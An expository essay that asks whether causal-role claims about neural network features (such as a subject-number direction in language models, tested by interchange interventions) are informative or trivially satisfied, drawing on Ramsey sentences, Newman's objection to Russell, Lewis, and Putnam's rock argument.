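# Whether causal-role descriptions of neural network features are informative or trivially satisfied

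## What a causal-role description of a feature says

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. The parts of a network come without labels, so researchers usually identify a part by its causal role, meaning what normally sets its value and what changes when someone changes that value. Philosophers have argued since the 1920s about how much such descriptions convey. A description by role alone may be true of nearly any system with the right behaviour and enough parts, in which case it reveals little about the system's internals. Interpretability researchers now face the same worry about their findings.

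For example, English verbs agree with their subjects in grammatical number, so "the key" goes with "is" and "the keys" with "are". A language model, a network that computes a probability for every possible next word, has to choose the right verb form even when another noun stands in between, as in "The key next to the cabinets". Several researchers claim that models do this using one internal direction, where the subject noun sets the position along the direction and that position controls the verb.

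A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and produces another list. A language model has hundreds or thousands of activations for each word at each layer. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space specifies a fixed weight for each number in a weighted sum. A feature is an internal variable of the network, such as a direction, that someone claims stands for something. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that someone claims carries out a task. In current language models, the components are mostly attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another, and blocks of neurons, which work on each position separately.

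Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced a subject-verb agreement circuit in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They took pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject, ran the model on one sentence, and copied in activations from its run on the other, one component at a time, to see which changed the verb. Among the attention heads, head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect. Its output at the last word separates singular from plural subjects along a single direction. One neuron in the same layer responds to that direction. Positive values of the neuron raise the probability of "are" and "were", and negative values raise that of "is", "has" and "was". They then added the direction found on English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones, which changed singular verbs to plural. Subtracting it changed plural verbs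 to singular, and the other leading predictions mostly stayed the same.

Before Gemma was released, *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reported a similar encoding in BERT, an earlier language model. The encoding is at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last, and is more scattered in between. The broadest version of the claim comes from Schiffman's *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026), which found one such axis in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. Schiffman's score is the probability that a model leans further towards plural verbs on a plural prompt than on a singular one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The models still scored at least 0.91 with everything but the axis deleted, and at most 0.10 with the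 axis reversed. On "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the axis lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Deleting only the axis lowered the score to 0.25 or less, although a model with no information about number should score about 0.5. The remaining information must therefore favor the wrong number, and the distracting noun ("cabinets") is a plausible cause. The measurements are still strong, though Schiffman concedes that keeping, deleting and steering a subspace are not enough to describe a mechanism fully.

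### The claim as a Ramsey sentence

The method for writing out a causal-role description comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and David Lewis states it most clearly in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). Lewis starts from a theory that introduces a new word, which he calls a T-term. He calls every word that people understood beforehand an O-term. The O stands for "old" or "original", so an O-term need not refer to anything observable.

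In the grammar case the new term is "the number state", and the theory is short. The number state has one value when the subject is singular and another when it is plural, and if someone changes the number state while leaving the sentence alone, the verb changes to match. The old terms are "subject", "singular", "verb", "changes" and so on. Write *t* for the new term and *o* for all the old ones together. The construction then has three lines:

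- T(*t*, *o*): the number state has one value for singular subjects and another for plural ones, and changing it changes the verb.
- T(*x*, *o*): *x* has one value for singular subjects and another for plural ones, and changing it changes the verb.
- ∃*x* T(*x*, *o*): there is an *x* such that *x* has one value for singular subjects and another for plural ones, and changing it changes the verb.

The middle line is neither true nor false by itself. Only some things satisfy it, and those that do are realisers of the theory. The last line, the Ramsey sentence, is true if at least one realiser exists.

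The Ramsey sentence on the bottom line loses surprisingly little of the original theory on the top line. As Lewis points out, any sentence made up wholly of old terms follows from one exactly when it follows from the other, so someone who only wants predictions about nouns and verbs can use either. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates this with a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. The story would have explained just as much if the detective had begun it with "There exist X, Y and Z such that".

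The detective's story has three unknowns, and a theory of a circuit also has several. In Gemma, the description of the number signal mentions the neurons that respond to it, and the description of those neurons mentions the signal. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, explain why such descriptions need not be circular. A rich enough theory can specify all its unknowns at once, each by its place in the whole pattern.

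So far the new term has dropped out. Lewis wanted it back, with a definition. His proposal is that *t* names the one thing that satisfies T(*x*, *o*):

*t* = the *x* such that T(*x*, *o*)

If nothing satisfies the formula, the term names nothing. Chemists now say this of "phlogiston", their predecessors' term for a substance they thought burning bodies gave off. If several things satisfy the formula, Lewis also prefers to say that the term names nothing.

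Uniqueness matters to Lewis because he wants to deduce identities. In the philosophy of mind, he argues that a mental state is by definition the occupant of a certain causal role, and that physiology may show some neural state to be the occupant of that role. It would then follow that the two states are identical. The same argument in interpretability is that the number state is the occupant of the agreement role, experiments show that a certain direction in layer 13 is the occupant of that role, and so the number state is that direction. If two directions occupy the role, however, the experiments show only that each is *an* occupant. No identity follows, and an engineer who wanted to monitor the number state would not know which direction to monitor.

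Lewis thought we could reasonably hope, but never be certain, that a good theory has a unique realisation. A stronger theory is less likely to have several realisers but more likely to have none. John Winnie had announced a proof that scientific theories cannot have unique realisations. Lewis accepted the proof but replied that Winnie let some old words, such as "is bigger than", change their meaning when applied to the theory's hidden entities. If those words keep their meanings, the proof does not rule out unique realisation.

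As this reply shows, a role description rules things out through its old terms, and the vaguer those terms are, the more things satisfy the description. Max Newman's objection to Bertrand Russell concerns the extreme case, in which the description specifies almost nothing about the relations and logic alone nearly guarantees that something satisfies it.

The little theory of the number state is too loose because it doesn't restrict *x* to one place in the network. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà copied early-layer activations at the position of the subject noun, the verb changed sharply to match. Those activations also differ between singular and plural subjects, so they satisfy the formula as well as the head's output in layer 13 does. Every link in the chain from noun to verb is a candidate for *x*. To single out one link, the theory needs further old terms, such as "at the last word" and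 "in the output of layer 13".

### Testing the claim by intervention

"Changing it changes the verb" is also vague about how to make the change and what should happen afterwards. Researchers specify both by comparing the network with an algorithm written as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. They suppose that it adds the first two and then adds the third. Apart from the inputs, the causal model for this hypothesis has three variables:

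- S₁ = *x* + *y*
- *w* = *z*
- S₂ = S₁ + *w*, which is the output

On the input (1, 2, 3), the model gives S₁ = 3, *w* = 3 and S₂ = 6. On (4, 5, 6), it gives S₁ = 9, *w* = 6 and S₂ = 15. An interchange intervention runs a system on one input, the base, while setting an internal variable to the value it has on another input, the source. With (1, 2, 3) as base and (4, 5, 6) as source, intervening on S₁ changes it from 3 to 9. *w* stays at 3, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

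Now the experimenter does the same to the network, to test the hypothesis that some group of activations, L₁, holds *x* + *y*. The experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but overwrites L₁ with the values it had on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 12. An output of 6 would mean that L₁ makes no difference here, and 15 would suggest that L₁ already holds the full total. The output would be 9 if L₁ held only *x* (4 + 2 + 3) or only *y* (1 + 5 + 3), so the two cases can't be distinguished with this pair of inputs, and one swap is never enough. With inputs from 0 to 9, there are a thousand possible triples and a million ordered pairs of triples. The hypothesis requires the network and the model to agree on every pair, and it requires the same for *w* and its own location, L₂.

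An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when every intervention on the algorithm has an effect that matches the effect of the corresponding intervention on the network. In the basic version of the definition, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons. The groups do not overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group.

Neurons rarely divide so neatly among variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) gives a small example. Two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two activations, which feed an output that is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so input (1, 0) yields about (0.94, −0.34) and input (0, 1) yields about (0.34, 0.94). Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the experimenter wants to carry over only the value of the first input. The network should then act as if both inputs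 were 1, and its output should be 1. Copying the first activation from the source gives (0.94, 0.94), a pattern that no input produces, and the output is 0. If the experimenter instead undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the activations become (1.28, 0.60), which is the pattern for (1, 1), and the output is 1.

The rotation in this example is an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a network's activations into new coordinates that researchers can match to an algorithm's variables. Researchers intervene on the new coordinates, then use the inverse of the map to convert the result back into network activations. The agreement axis is also such a coordinate. Researchers change it by moving the activations along one direction while holding the other coordinates fixed, and it need not correspond to any single neuron.

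*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out three views of where a network keeps its information: in separate neurons, in linear subspaces (directions and combinations of directions), or in curved regions of any shape. Each view allows more maps than the one before. Most applied work assumes linearity, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it. In Lewis's terms, the choice of view determines what the variable *x* may range over. The formula T(*x*, *o*) can stay the same while the possible realisers grow from a list of neurons to every invertible re-description of the activations.

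Real networks seldom match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report a degree of match. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. IIA compares only outputs, so a score of 100% means that the network and the algorithm gave the same output on every swap tested, under the chosen map.

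Interpreting a score below 100% requires a baseline. The more interesting baseline is the score for a location that has no effect on a network that does the task perfectly. This network still gives the normal answer for the base input after every swap, so it scores a point whenever the swap should have changed nothing. For an output with two possible values, people often use 50% instead, because a network that answered at random would agree with the algorithm half the time.

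How often that happens depends on the inputs. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has an inner variable that records whether the first pair matches. With three shapes, a pair matches in a third of all inputs, so base and source agree on this variable with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. A swap at an idle location would therefore have an IIA of about 56%, or 3,645 of the 6,561 possible swaps. The idle location would score zero if the experimenter chose only base-source pairs that disagree on the variable, as in a set that always swaps singular for plural. If the experimenter always used the same input as base and source, IIA would equal ordinary accuracy on the task. A reported IIA of 80% therefore means little unless the reader knows which swaps were tested.

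### Three complaints

Critics of role descriptions make three complaints that are easy to run together, and an answer to one can leave the others untouched.

One way a causal-role description can be trivial is that nearly everything satisfies it. Its Ramsey sentence would then be true whatever the system was like inside. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm fits any network if there is no limit on the alignment map. A high IIA cannot answer this complaint, because a trivially satisfied description would also produce one. The useful evidence comes from other systems. If the same search found an equally good number direction in a copy of Gemma with random weights, the direction in the trained model would be no evidence of what training had put there.

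Another complaint is that several things in the same system can satisfy the description, so it doesn't pick out a single feature. This can happen even if the description is demanding and most networks fail it. Butterfield and Gomes likewise distinguish having too many candidates from Newman's point that logic guarantees a realiser. Schiffman's example is small networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. The networks add by a kind of rotation, and one rotation would be enough. After long training with a penalty on large weights, they contained nearly all of the 26 different rotations that can do the job, so no single rotation can be identified as the one that carries the sum.

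Variation between networks is less of a problem. Schiffman also trained three networks on one simple prediction task and found that each kept the relevant information in a three-dimensional subspace nearly perpendicular to those of the others. Lewis replied to such cases, as Butterfield and Gomes repeat, that the winning lottery number can be 17 this week and 137 last week without any mystery. Similarly, a role needs one occupant per network, but that occupant may differ between networks.

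The remaining objection is that something can satisfy the description even though the system does not use it. Researchers first met this problem with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues built a network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no causal effect on the output. Interventions were meant to solve this problem, and they do for probes. But the theory of the number state makes two claims: the subject noun sets the value of *x*, and changing *x* changes the verb. These can both be true even if the ordinary variation in *x* does not determine the verb in an ordinary sentence. Similarly, touching the right two wires together starts a car, but it does not follow that the driver's key works by connecting those wires.

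Deleting the candidate is a partial check, and its result can disagree with the steering result. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Schiffman found that reversing a subspace at the last word switched the predicted name in all six models, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Deletion did impair the behaviour when Schiffman applied it at two positions in the sentence together, so the most likely explanation is that the models use the subspace and also have a second way to get the answer. The steering result alone would also be consistent with the models never using the subspace.

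## Russell's structural knowledge and Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell's interest in structure came from a problem about perception. We see colours and hear notes, but physics describes light waves and vibrations of the air, which we never perceive as such. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) asked what our perceptions entitle us to conclude about their causes. He assumed that when two simultaneous perceptions differ, their causes differ too. If notes form a series from low to high, their causes must also form a series in some respect, but we can't tell what that respect is like in itself. Similarly, two objects we see in different directions must differ in some physical respect that corresponds to direction, but physical direction need share only its mathematical properties with visual direction. Russell concluded that "wherever we infer from perceptions, it is only structure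 that we can validly infer".

Russell gave "structure" an exact meaning. Two relations have the same structure if we can pair the things in one with the things in the other, one to one, so that two things stand in the first relation exactly when their partners stand in the second. An accurate map has the same structure as the region it maps, and a gramophone record has the same structure as the music. Relations with the same structure share every property that we can state in purely logical vocabulary. One such property is transitivity. A relation is transitive if it holds between *x* and *z* whenever it holds between *x* and *y* and between *y* and *z*. A physicist could therefore know many of a hidden relation's mathematical properties without knowing which relation it was.

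Max Newman was a Cambridge mathematician whom Russell had thanked in the preface for help with the book. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman found the theory very attractive. It allows some knowledge of things we never perceive, roughly what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description. But he argued that the theory in Russell's strict form leaves us almost nothing to know about them.

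### The argument with four things

Newman illustrates structure with a society of four people. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A. A and C are strangers, and so are B and D. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other, we get a ring.

Now take any other four things, such as a teapot, the Moon, an oak and a bicycle, and pair them with the people:

- A with the teapot
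- B with the Moon
- C with the oak
- D with the bicycle

We can define a new relation, *linking*, by saying that two of these things are linked exactly when their partners know each other. The teapot is then linked to the Moon, the Moon to the oak, the oak to the bicycle and the bicycle to the teapot. The teapot is not linked to the oak, nor the Moon to the bicycle. Linking has the same structure as acquaintance because we defined it that way. We used no fact about the four things except that there is one for each person.

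Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), writes out the general proof, which is just as short. Start with a set *D* and some relations on it, and take any set *X* that is at least as large. There is then a function φ that sends each member of *D* to a different member of *X*. For each relation *R* on *D*, define its copy on *X*:

φ(*R*) = the set of all (φ(*d*₁), …, φ(*d*ₙ)) such that (*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) is in *R*

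The copies have the same structure as the originals. If *X* is larger than *D*, they occupy only part of it.

"Some relation forms a ring on these four things" is therefore true of any four things. Four things make six pairs, and each pair is either linked or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, of which three are rings. If we learn that *acquaintance* forms a ring among four people, A, B, C and D, we can rule out the other 61 patterns. Learning that *some relation* forms a ring among them doesn't let us rule out any, so we learn only that there are four people.

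Newman argued that, on Russell's view, all we can know about the physical world is that there is some relation with respect to which it has structure W. But any collection of the right size has structure W with respect to some relation. So the number of things in the world would be the only thing we knew about it that we could not have deduced from logic alone.

That can't be right, because physicists discover structure by collecting evidence. Newman's example is whether matter consists of atoms, which he takes to be a question about structure. He compares matter to the London Underground, which we understand best by studying the plan of each station and then a map that shows each station as a single dot. Matter is atomic if it divides into groups in a similar way. Physicists had gathered strong evidence that it does, but Russell's theory implies that they needed none once they knew how many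 things there were.

Newman also considers the complaint that a copied relation is just a list of pairs. He calls a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he shows that excluding fictitious relations does not help. Suppose four events are named *a*, α, β and γ, and we want a relation linking *a* to each of the other three and nothing else. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is trivial but not fictitious. Russell could then insist on an *important* relation. Newman replies that we know only which things the competing relations hold between, and this is the same for all of them, so we have no basis for calling one more important than another.

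Russell conceded Newman's objection in a letter of April 1928, much of which Demopoulos and Friedman reproduce in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. He wrote that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed the point, and that he had never really meant that we know only structure. He had assumed that events we perceive can overlap in space and time with events we don't, and that this overlap is a relation we can perceive.

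Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, disputes the usual reading of Russell's letter. Russell remarks there that a claim about the number of things is less trivial than it looks if the number is finite. Landini thinks he meant "not finite". On this reading Russell was thinking of well-ordered events, which form a sequence where every group has a first member. The number of events fixes the structure of such a sequence only if that number is finite, and Russell's construction of space-time assumed infinitely many. Landini admits that the typed letter, which Russell checked before signing, shows no sign of a missing word. Even if Landini is right about what Russell had in mind, Newman's objection stands, because any collection of the right infinite size has *some* relation that orders it in the required way.

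### Ramsey sentences

Votsis recounts in *Is Structure Not Enough* that Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985. By then the relevant question was whether the objection applied to Ramsey sentences. Structural realists, who want to believe more than a theory's predictions but less than the whole theory, have proposed that the Ramsey sentence expresses what they believe. A Ramsey sentence keeps a theory's old terms, so it isn't purely structural, and those terms might be enough to block the objection.

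Demopoulos and Friedman argue that constraints on a structural description are not enough to answer Newman's objection if they apply only to things we can observe. They claim that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence follows from set theory alone, provided that the world contains the right number of things. Two theories that made the same predictions would then be equally true, even if they described the unobserved world very differently.

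A toy theory about magnetic stones makes this easier to see. Call anything too small to see a grain, and suppose that some grains have a hidden property, being polar. The theory is that a stone attracts iron exactly when it contains a polar grain. Anyone can check whether a stone attracts iron. "Polar" is a theoretical term, and "contains" connects something we can see to something we can't. If we replace both, the Ramsey sentence is:

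There are a property *P* and a relation *C* such that, for every stone, the stone attracts iron exactly when it stands in *C* to some grain that has *P*.

This is true if there is at least one grain in the universe, however far it is from any stone. Let *P* hold of every grain, and let *C* hold between a stone and a grain exactly when the stone attracts iron. Then every stone that attracts iron has *C* to a grain with *P*, and no other stone does.

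Ketland gives the exact general result, under three assumptions:

- The theory divides things into observable and unobservable ones. It divides relations into observational relations, which hold only among observable things; theoretical relations, which hold only among unobservable things; and mixed relations, which connect the two.
- The Ramsey sentence replaces the words for mixed relations as well as those for theoretical ones.
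- "There is a relation" ranges over every set of pairs, triples and so on, however arbitrary. Logicians call this the full reading.

Under these assumptions, the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a full model that is observationally correct and has the right number of unobservable things. A model is a collection of things, with relations on them, that makes the theory true. It is observationally correct if its observable part has the same structure as the actual observable things and their relations.

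If the Ramsey sentence is true, the actual things, together with whatever relations make it true, form a model of the required kind. Conversely, suppose such a model exists. Because the model is observationally correct, we can pair its observable things with the actual ones in a way that preserves the observational relations. Because it has as many unobservable things as there actually are, we can pair those with the actual ones in any way. We then copy the model's theoretical and mixed relations along these pairings. The actual things, with the copied relations, satisfy the theory, so the Ramsey sentence is true.

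The result also corrects a detail in Demopoulos and Friedman. They required only that the theory's observational consequences be true, which is slightly weaker than requiring an observationally correct model. Ketland shows the difference with an example from arithmetic, treating statements about ordinary numbers as the "observations". The theory has only true consequences about numbers, but it also introduces a further property. It implies that some number has this property, but also that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, that 2 lacks it, and so on. No model of this theory can contain just the ordinary numbers. In a real scientific case, the difference would presumably matter only if there were infinitely many observable things, so the correction makes little practical difference.

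Structural realists can more easily dispute the assumptions. In *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, Zahar (2004) replies that the charge of triviality ignores the central role of observation in science. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a Ramsey sentence is only a claim about how many things exist. But Ketland's theorem already takes into account everything the theory gets right about observable things, and the Ramsey sentence adds only that claim about number.

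The assumption about mixed relations is much less secure. Ketland found no explicit discussion of whether to replace them, and replaces them "pending further clarification". He also points out that the three-way division is odd, since length, for instance, has to become three different relations depending on whether the things being compared are visible. He adopts the division because he thinks his opponents need it.

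### Winnie's argument and Lewis's answer

John Winnie and David Lewis had already disagreed about the mixed relations. In *The Implicit Definition of Theoretical Terms* (1967), Winnie used a copying argument to show that a theory never has just one interpretation. Demopoulos and Friedman distinguish this result from Newman's concern that consistency seems to be enough for truth.

The ring of four illustrates Winnie's method. One ring joins A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Swapping B and C throughout gives a ring that joins A to C, C to B, B to D and D to A. This is a different relation, because it joins A to C instead of B, but it has the same structure. Both relations fit the description "the relation that forms a ring on these four", so the description doesn't pick out anything. This is a serious problem for Lewis's definitions, which need a unique realiser.

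Lewis answered that Winnie lets words such as "is bigger than" change their meaning when they apply to hidden things. Suppose the four things all have different sizes, and add to the theory that the biggest and the smallest are not joined. There are three possible rings, and each pair of things is unjoined in exactly one of them, so only one ring fits the new theory. Swapping two things will either give the same ring or break the rule about size. Winnie could make a ring that breaks the rule fit the theory only by swapping the sizes too, which would change the meaning of "bigger".

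Lewis's answer works against Winnie, but that doesn't mean it works against Newman, because a description can single out one relation and still be true of almost anything. The improved theory has exactly one realiser, but it also has one in every set of four things of different sizes. We therefore learn from its Ramsey sentence only that there are four things, no two the same size.

### Adding more than structure

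A structural realist can still learn from Lewis's answer and keep more of the theory's vocabulary. In the theory of the stones, "contains" seems to mean the same for a grain in a stone as for a pea in a pod. If we keep it and replace only "polar", the Ramsey sentence becomes "there is a property *P* such that a stone attracts iron exactly when it contains a grain with *P*". A grain on the far side of the Moon can no longer stand in for one inside the stone, and Ketland's theorem no longer applies.

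The new sentence is still weak. Let *P* hold of exactly the grains inside stones that attract iron. Since no grain is inside two separate stones, the sentence is true as long as every stone that attracts iron contains at least one grain. The original theory implied that these grains have something in common that other grains lack. The Ramsey sentence doesn't require this, because any set of grains counts as a property. A retained word adds more in some theories than in others, but it doesn't restrict the variables that remain.

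Keeping the word also requires knowledge beyond structure, because we have to know that unseen things stand in the relation of containment, which we understand from seen things. Common sense allows such knowledge, but Russell's official theory did not. Newman adds that once we admit one relation of this kind, it is fair to ask why we can't know other non-structural properties of the unseen world directly.

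Newman suggested that Russell could save his theory by keeping a causal term. He thought Russell would have to say that we know directly what it means for two unperceived events to be causally adjacent, and that physics describes the structure of the world with respect to that relation. This claim would not be trivially true, because copying shows only that *some* relation has the structure, and we need experiments to find out whether causal adjacency does.

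We can strengthen the theory of the stones by adding that the polar grains in a stone make it attract iron. If we keep "make" in the Ramsey sentence, the easiest choice for *P* is the set of grains that make their stone attract iron. The sentence then requires every stone that attracts iron to contain a grain that makes it do so. This would be false if the attraction came from a current flowing round the outside of the stone, so the sentence now constrains what the hidden world is like. However, it would still be true if different grains produced the attraction in quite different ways, because it doesn't require them to share a single property.

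Demopoulos and Friedman object to the way Russell came by this causal knowledge. In 1927 his theory of what we know directly did not include causal or spatial relations among unperceived events. After Newman's objection, Russell counted these relations as directly known, although nothing else in the theory had changed. Demopoulos and Friedman accept that this could resolve the problem, but they don't find it convincing without a better account of direct knowledge. Newman had a related worry that we learn what causal adjacency is from pairs of perceptions and then have to extend the idea to the parts of an atom.

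Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Russell because they understand the causal terms in their descriptions, "sets" and "changes", and can test them at any point in a network. They are more like someone who knows which grains make a stone attract iron but has no restriction on *P*. The claim "there is an internal variable that carries the number of the subject" doesn't specify what counts as a variable. If any function of the activations counts, a researcher can group whatever patterns of activation have the right effects and call the group one value of the variable. The causal claim could then be true even if the patterns had nothing else in common.

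The obvious remedy is to restrict what counts as a property. Rudolf Carnap tried this in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), where he hoped to define every scientific concept by structure alone, starting from one basic relation of remembered similarity. He wanted to define even this basic relation by its structure. He saw that shuffling the basic elements would produce other relations with the same structure, so he required the relation to be "founded", meaning roughly that we can experience it as natural. He proposed to treat "founded" as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman reject this as absurd, since whether a relation is natural is not a matter of logic.

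Later philosophers dropped the claim about logic and kept the restriction. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam made an argument much like Newman's against the view that even an ideal theory could be false. As Landini explains, Merrill replied in 1980 that not every set of things corresponds to a physical property, so an interpretation built by copying may not be acceptable. Lewis developed the idea in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). In his view there is a property for every possible collection of things, but only a small minority of properties are natural, and things that share a natural property really resemble each other. Being an electron would be a good candidate for a natural property, unlike being either an electron or a teapot.

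If *P* has to be natural in this sense, the Ramsey sentence about the stones regains most of the content it had lost. It now requires the stones that attract iron to contain grains that share some real similarity, which grains in other stones lack, so an arbitrary collection of grains no longer satisfies it. We don't have to know what the similarity is, so the structural realist can still admit a good deal of ignorance.

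Newman would have had two objections to Lewis's restriction to natural relations. First, Lewis is prepared to accept naturalness as a basic notion if he can't explain it in other terms, and Newman had already said that it would be absurd to count importance among the unanalysable qualities of the world. Second, Newman wanted evidence that the restriction excludes anything. If every structure were produced by some natural relation, the Ramsey sentence would be as trivial as before. Lewis has a better answer to this objection, because he thinks natural relations are rare. If only ten natural relations could link the four things in Newman's example, they could produce at most ten of the 64 patterns, and finding that one of them formed a ring would be a real discovery.

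Putnam replied to Merrill that we can only say which properties are physical by looking at the predicates and axioms our physical theory adopts. The word "physical" would then be one more piece of theory that Putnam could reinterpret. Landini calls the result a stalemate, and it is hard to see how either side could persuade the other. Anyone who uses naturalness has to take it as known that the unseen world has a privileged set of properties, and that our word "natural" applies to them.

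Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, in *Ramseyfication and Theoretical Content* (2006), looked for a different restriction and concluded that the best defence is to write the Ramsey sentence with intensional operators, such as "it is a law that". The truth of a sentence containing such an operator depends on more than which things actually have which properties. The sentence about the stones would become "There is a property *P* such that it is a law that a stone attracts iron exactly when it contains a grain with *P*."

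This excludes a fixed list of grains. Suppose *P* just means being on the list, and someone heats a stone until it stops attracting iron. The stone still contains the same grains, and they are still on the list, so the supposed law fails. The original theory avoids this problem because heat can stop a grain from being polar.

But a property need not have the same members in every situation, so we can apply the copying argument to each possible situation separately. For each one, let *P* hold of the grains that are inside stones attracting iron in that situation. The required law then holds as long as it is a law that every stone that attracts iron contains a grain, which is our earlier weak result restated as a law. Demopoulos and Friedman note that Putnam had already extended his argument to every possible world in this way. They also reject the suggestion to admit only properties that can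 appear in laws, because those are the properties we are trying to identify.

The appeal to laws therefore succeeds only if a law is more than a pattern that holds in every possible situation, or if *P* ranges over only some of the ways of assigning grains to situations. A structural realist must already know what makes something a law among unperceived things to take the first option, and must rely on Lewis's natural properties again to take the second.

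## Putnam's rock and the conditions for running a program

Newman's copying argument is about relations among things. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam applied a similar method to the states of a single thing over time. He was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to run the right program, whatever the hardware. On this view, a program is a causal-role description that physical states realise. Putnam claimed that every ordinary object realises every program of a certain simple kind. If so, either rocks have minds or running a program is not enough to have one. Putnam concluded that functionalism cannot be the foundation for a theory of mind.

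The simple programs are finite automata without inputs. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Without inputs, the next state depends only on the current one. If A leads to B and B leads to A, the automaton goes A, B, A, B, like a car's indicator light going on and off.

Putnam did not say exactly what it takes for an object to run an automaton, but Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs a definition from his discussion. There must be a mapping from the object's physical states to the automaton's states. Whenever the object is in a physical state that maps to one of the automaton's states, this must cause it to move to a physical state that maps to the automaton's next state.

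### The construction

Even a rock that looks unchanging changes slightly between 12:00 and 12:04, because its atoms vibrate and radiation and gravity from its surroundings act on it. Putnam argues that these outside influences include natural clocks, so the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let r₁ be the collection of total states it passes through in the first minute, and let r₂, r₃ and r₄ be the collections for the next three minutes. Since no total state recurs, none belongs to more than one collection.

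Now define two broader states of the rock:

- *a*: the rock is in r₁ or r₃
- *b*: the rock is in r₂ or r₄

The rock is in *a* for the first minute, *b* for the second, *a* for the third and *b* for the fourth. If we map *a* to A and *b* to B, it goes through the sequence A, B, A, B. To get A, B, C, A from the same four minutes, we instead define *a* as "r₁ or r₄", *b* as r₂ and *c* as r₃. We decide which machine state we need in each minute and define the physical states to match, so the only fact we use about the rock is that r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ are all different.

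Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that many legitimate physical states are disjunctions like "r₁ or r₃". Very different arrangements of particles can give a rock the same electric charge, and one state of a computer may be a signal in any of several components. Many people's first objection is that "r₁ or r₃" isn't a real physical state, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this, because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states would exclude the right states.

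John Searle reached a similar conclusion more informally. In the 1992 version that Sprevak describes, a computer is running Microsoft Word in front of a brick wall. The wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, so Searle thinks some pattern in it almost certainly has the same structure as the computer's electrical activity, in which case the wall is running Word too. We could reasonably ask Searle to produce the pattern. Putnam's argument is stronger because it includes a method for constructing one, and it also works for smaller objects.

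### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. If one extra photon had hit the rock at noon, its total states would have been slightly different and might not have belonged to any of the four collections, in which case the rock would have been in neither *a* nor *b*. A system that runs a program has to get from A to B reliably, on different occasions and in different surroundings.

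Putnam argued that being in state *a* determines that the rock will go into state *b*, but he took as given everything that acts on the rock during the following minute. Chalmers replied that this is hardly more interesting than saying that if we fix the rock's next state, its next state is fixed.

A program also has rules for situations that may never come up. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B forever if it starts in A, but also has a third state, C, which leads to A. To run this automaton, a system must have some state that maps to C, and if the system were in that state, it would have to go to A next. Putnam's rock has no such state, because the construction reproduces only one run of the program.

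Chalmers then shows that a rock needs only a clock and a dial to meet both demands. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever the surroundings, and the dial is a part that stays at whatever setting someone gives it. Sprevak suggests putting a wristwatch inside the object as the clock, and marks on the rock could serve as the dial.

For the automaton with three states, we can label the rock's states by clock reading and dial setting:

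| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A | B |
| **Dial at 2** | C | A | B | A |

Suppose the dial is actually at 1, so the rock alternates between A and B. If it had been at 2, the rock would have started in C and gone to A and then B. A corresponds to the disjunction of four cells in the table, and from any of them the rock would go to B as long as the clock kept running. Chalmers deals with the last column by assuming that the clock never runs out of new states. For an automaton with more states, we add more dial settings. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every finite automaton without inputs, even when we require the right transitions in situations that never arise.

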